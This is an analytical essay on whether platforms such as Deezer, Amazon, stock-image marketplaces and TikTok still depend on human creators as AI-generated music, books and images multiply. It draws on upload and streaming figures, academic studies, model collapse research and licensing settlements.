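We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) dates the 28 per cent figure to June 2025, but Music In Africa dates the same 30,000 tracks a day to September. Sources also disagree on the latest milestone, which Deezer announced in July 2026. Deezer reports in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that AI music's share of uploads peaked at more than 50 per cent in June, whereas The Next Web applies that figure to the whole month.

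The daily number seems to have stopped growing since then. It was still nearly 90,000 in October, according to Wendel, and in mid-November, when Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* put the share at more than half of daily uploads.

AI-generated uploads grew ninefold in a year and a half while musicians' uploads hardly changed, so AI's share of new tracks rose from a tenth to about half. The low figure for September may only be due to rounding.

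Deezer's cumulative totals are hard to reconcile with the daily averages it reports. It tagged 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and had detected more than 42 million by the end of August 2026. The difference is about 118,000 a day over the first eight months of 2026, well above the highest daily average it has reported for any month. Improved software may have found generated tracks that Deezer had accepted earlier, but the company doesn't explain the gap.

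### What people play on Deezer

AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company identified up to 85 per cent of those streams as fraudulent in 2025. Across the whole catalogue, 8 per cent of streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85 per cent of the streams of AI-generated tracks are fraudulent, genuine listening to them makes up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

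In November 2025 Deezer reported that AI-generated tracks made up about 0.5 per cent of streams and that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. At that maximum, genuine listening to these tracks would be about 0.15 per cent of all streams, and it could be somewhat higher if fraud was lower.

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so fraud hurts musicians because money paid for fake streams reduces everyone else's share. Deezer withholds royalties for fake streams and, since July, has also been removing AI-generated tracks that are used for fraud or haven't been played for six months.

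Generated tracks make up half of uploads to Deezer but less than half a per cent of genuine streams. These figures don't show that listeners prefer human music by a hundred to one, because uploads are all new tracks, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including older music. Most new human songs also get very few plays. If a tenth of Deezer's streams went to tracks uploaded since detection began, and generated tracks got 0.3 per cent of all streams, they would have 3 per cent of the listening to new music. That is still far below half, but ten times their share of all streams. Deezer hasn't published the share of streams that goes to these newer tracks, which is needed to make the actual comparison.

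The 13.4 million tracks tagged as AI-generated in 2025 equal about 11 per cent of Deezer's catalogue of 120 million, not the roughly 1 per cent given in Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

Deezer attributes AI-generated tracks' small share of streams to its policy of not recommending them. A service that promoted them would presumably see a larger share, and many new Deezer users had already saved some on other services. But popular demand isn't obviously growing. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, partly because some people who had liked the idea turned against it.

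Detection errors are unlikely to matter much for fully generated tracks. Deezer says its software misses about 2 in 1,000 of them and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, it would miss about 180 generated tracks a day and flag fewer than 9 human ones. These are Deezer's own figures for a product it sells, and they may not hold for tracks from new generators.

Mixed work is a bigger limitation. Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* explains that the software targets only fully generated tracks. If a singer generates the backing for her song and records the vocals herself, Deezer counts the song as human. The service still needs her but no longer needs a drummer or bass player, and none of Deezer's figures would show that change.

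At least 97 per cent of streams on Deezer go to music made at least partly by humans, and the service would presumably lose most of its subscribers if that music vanished. Deezer therefore still depends heavily on musicians by the measure that matters most for the analogy.

### Books

Amazon, which sells most of the world's e-books, doesn't tell readers which ones contain AI text. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that the number of new e-books appearing on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, to about 300,000. Amazon told a reporter that its internal figures showed less growth, but it wouldn't share them (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

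Reimers and Waldfogel ran AI detection on more than 50,000 titles. They found AI text in almost none from before 2023, 30 per cent from 2023, 45 per cent from 2024 and over 60 per cent by some point in 2025. The books with AI text attracted fewer readers on average, mostly because less experienced and less successful authors adopted AI more readily. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap in readership remained. AI books may therefore become closer substitutes for human-written ones as better authors start using AI, and the gap did narrow between 2023 and 2025.

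For self-published fiction, data are available on AI books' share of titles, sales and revenue. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels published since January 2023 and matched them to Amazon sales. Books in which the software classed more than a quarter of the text as AI made up 20 per cent of titles, 12.1 per cent of early sales and 11.3 per cent of early revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

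That is many times the share AI tracks have on Deezer, but the comparison is skewed in favour of AI books. The sample leaves out everything published before 2023, so AI novels in it don't compete with older books such as Agatha Christie's. It is also almost entirely self-published genre fiction, whose readers often want another book much like the last one. And a book that is 30 per cent AI may still have a human author who planned the plot and wrote most of the sentences. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

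Authors may go on writing for less money, which would reconcile the two studies' apparently conflicting findings on harm to authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before AI text became common had not cut their output of books without AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 and 2025, counting each book's revenue up to 90 days after publication, and found that revenue for books with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres.

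Reimers and Waldfogel calculated in the May version of their paper that AI books raised *consumer surplus*, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by about 7 per cent in 2025. The latest abstract, for *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest.

### Pictures, games and video

The best evidence that buyers will accept AI work in place of human work comes from stock images. In December 2022 a large marketplace began to accept AI images if artists labelled them, but kept its ban on AI images that show real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used 1,841 search terms, such as "road rage", to compare how the markets for images with and without real brands changed. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that changed both markets equally, such as a general fall in demand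 for images.

After the change, the number of new images each month rose by 78 per cent and sales by 39 per cent, but the number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by about 23 per cent, and sales of their images fell substantially. This is what one would expect from the rentier analogy. The shift was greatest in small markets for unusual subjects, some of which AI images took over almost completely. Non-AI pictures of people held up better, perhaps because buyers want a signed release from a real model.

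Some artists may have moved their work out of the branded category, where AI was banned, which would exaggerate the difference between the markets. AI can also replace human work unusually easily in this marketplace. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman at a petrol pump doesn't care who took it. She is more like someone playing a sleep playlist than a fan of a particular singer.

Audiences who follow artists can also turn to AI work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. After a well-known image generator launched, illustrators who didn't adopt AI posted less, and viewers bookmarked illustrations less often. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic's characters have to look the same from one panel to the next. That protection depended on what image generators could do at the time,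 and may not last.

Evidence about games and video is thinner. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. In July 2025, the consultancy Totally Human Media found disclosures on about a fifth of that year's new games and 7 per cent of the whole catalogue. A developer may be disclosing as little as one generated poster on a wall, so a disclosure doesn't mean that a game had no human makers.

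In 2025, the editing-software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-generated. A new account has no viewing history, so the result reflects what YouTube shows new users more than what regular users watch. Neither count measures how much money the platforms would lose if human game developers or video makers left.

### When Universal left TikTok

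Universal Music, the largest record company, came close to testing how far a platform depends on human creators in 2024. Its licence with TikTok expired on 31 January after the two sides failed to agree on royalties, protection from AI-generated music and users' safety. TikTok removed Universal's recordings and muted existing videos that used them. At the end of February it began removing songs by writers signed to Universal's publishing arm, including songs recorded by singers on other labels. TikTok estimated that Universal's recordings and songs together made up 20 to 30 per cent of the popular music on the app, depending on the country.

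The dispute lasted three months. TikTok doesn't appear to have published figures on whether people watched less during it, but the app kept working. Users could put another company's song on a video, and some uploaded sped-up copies of the missing songs.

Universal could also afford to wait. It said that TikTok provided only about 1 per cent of its revenue, which was €11.1 billion in 2023, so three months away would have cost it roughly €28 million. Its total revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was about 6 per cent higher than a year earlier. The dispute probably hurt its musicians more, because they lost a way of promoting new songs. Taylor Swift's recordings, which she owned, were back on TikTok in April, a week before her next album and before the dispute ended.

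Universal and TikTok announced a new licence at the start of May. They said it would pay artists and songwriters better and that TikTok would work with Universal to remove unauthorised AI-generated music. They didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell which company conceded on money. TikTok made some concession on AI, but it may have had other reasons to settle, since President Biden had just signed a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it.

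The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if all musicians left. Losing a quarter of popular songs may cost an app very little because the other three-quarters can replace them. If that loss cost TikTok 2 per cent of its revenue, losing all popular music could cost far more than 8 per cent, because users would have no other hits. TikTok relied on other human music during those three months. Generated songs would increase its bargaining power most if every record company withdrew at once.

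### Whether AI still needs new human work

Creators might also remain necessary because AI learns from their work. Chakrabarty and colleagues found signs of this in fiction. They looked for expressions that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. According to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*, such expressions covered 45 per cent of the text in top-selling books with substantial AI text, and a smaller share in top sellers without AI.

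Some researchers have argued that AI companies need a continuing supply of new human work, because models get worse when they are trained on their own output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on text from the first, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. They called this decline *model collapse*.

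This happens partly because rare things disappear. Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's songs is a sea shanty, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those songs. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is a shanty. If so, the successor has no shanties to learn from, and neither do the models that train on its songs.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI models can avoid collapse if each generation is trained on the original human data along with all the data generated since. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds one unit of error every generation, so ten generations produce ten units. If the data accumulate, the tenth generation adds only a hundredth of a unit, and the total stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. This suggests that AI companies can avoid collapse without new human work, as long as they keep the work they already have.

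Platforms may need new human work to keep up with changing tastes. A generator trained only on recordings from before 2010 could have made any amount of dance-pop, but it could not have learned the styles that came later. Suppose the illustrative platform could earn 90 alone, and that this amount falls by 5 each year without new human songs to train on. After four years it would be 70, and the creators' share would have risen from 5 to 15. To achieve this, all the creators would have to keep their new songs out of the training data for those four years, which probably means not releasing them.

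Stock-image creators produced less once they learned that their work was being used to train AI, according to research by Christian Peukert and colleagues that Reimers and Waldfogel cite. Goldberg and Lam warn that if artists leave, AI companies could eventually have less original work to train on. That might give the remaining artists more leverage, but only after many others had given up.

### Payment for past work

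Record companies have begun to charge AI companies for training on their music. In October 2025 Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio, which makes a music generator, and agreed to license music for a new service. Warner Music settled with Udio and its larger competitor Suno the following month. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated, and Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones. The companies said artists could choose whether to allow the use of their voices, but they didn't publish what they would pay.

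Authors hope for similar income. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the novelist David Baldacci argues that licences could make up for some of the sales that authors lose to AI books. This would help support them, but income from old books doesn't give authors leverage over what publishers do next. A retired singer or a dead singer's estate could collect licence fees, but neither could pressure a platform by refusing to make another album.

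Whether an AI company has to keep paying human creators largely determines how much it depends on them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment was for past conduct, and the judge had already ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which doesn't require permission. So if Anthropic buys copies, the writers can't threaten to withhold those books from its next model.

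HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 each in 2024 to let a technology company use a book for three years. An author can refuse to renew such a licence, but her refusal will matter little if the company is allowed to keep using models it has already trained, or if it has thousands of similar books.

The law could strengthen creators' position. When American courts decide whether AI training is fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original works. In an article from Stanford's business school, Goldberg says his results suggest that AI images substitute for the human-made images used to train the generators. Evidence that creators are easy to replace could help them win a right to payment, though it also weakens their threat to stop working.

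If an AI company must withdraw its model when a licence expires, the rights owner can renegotiate every few years. Record companies own most famous recordings, and they may prefer more money for themselves to better terms for their musicians.
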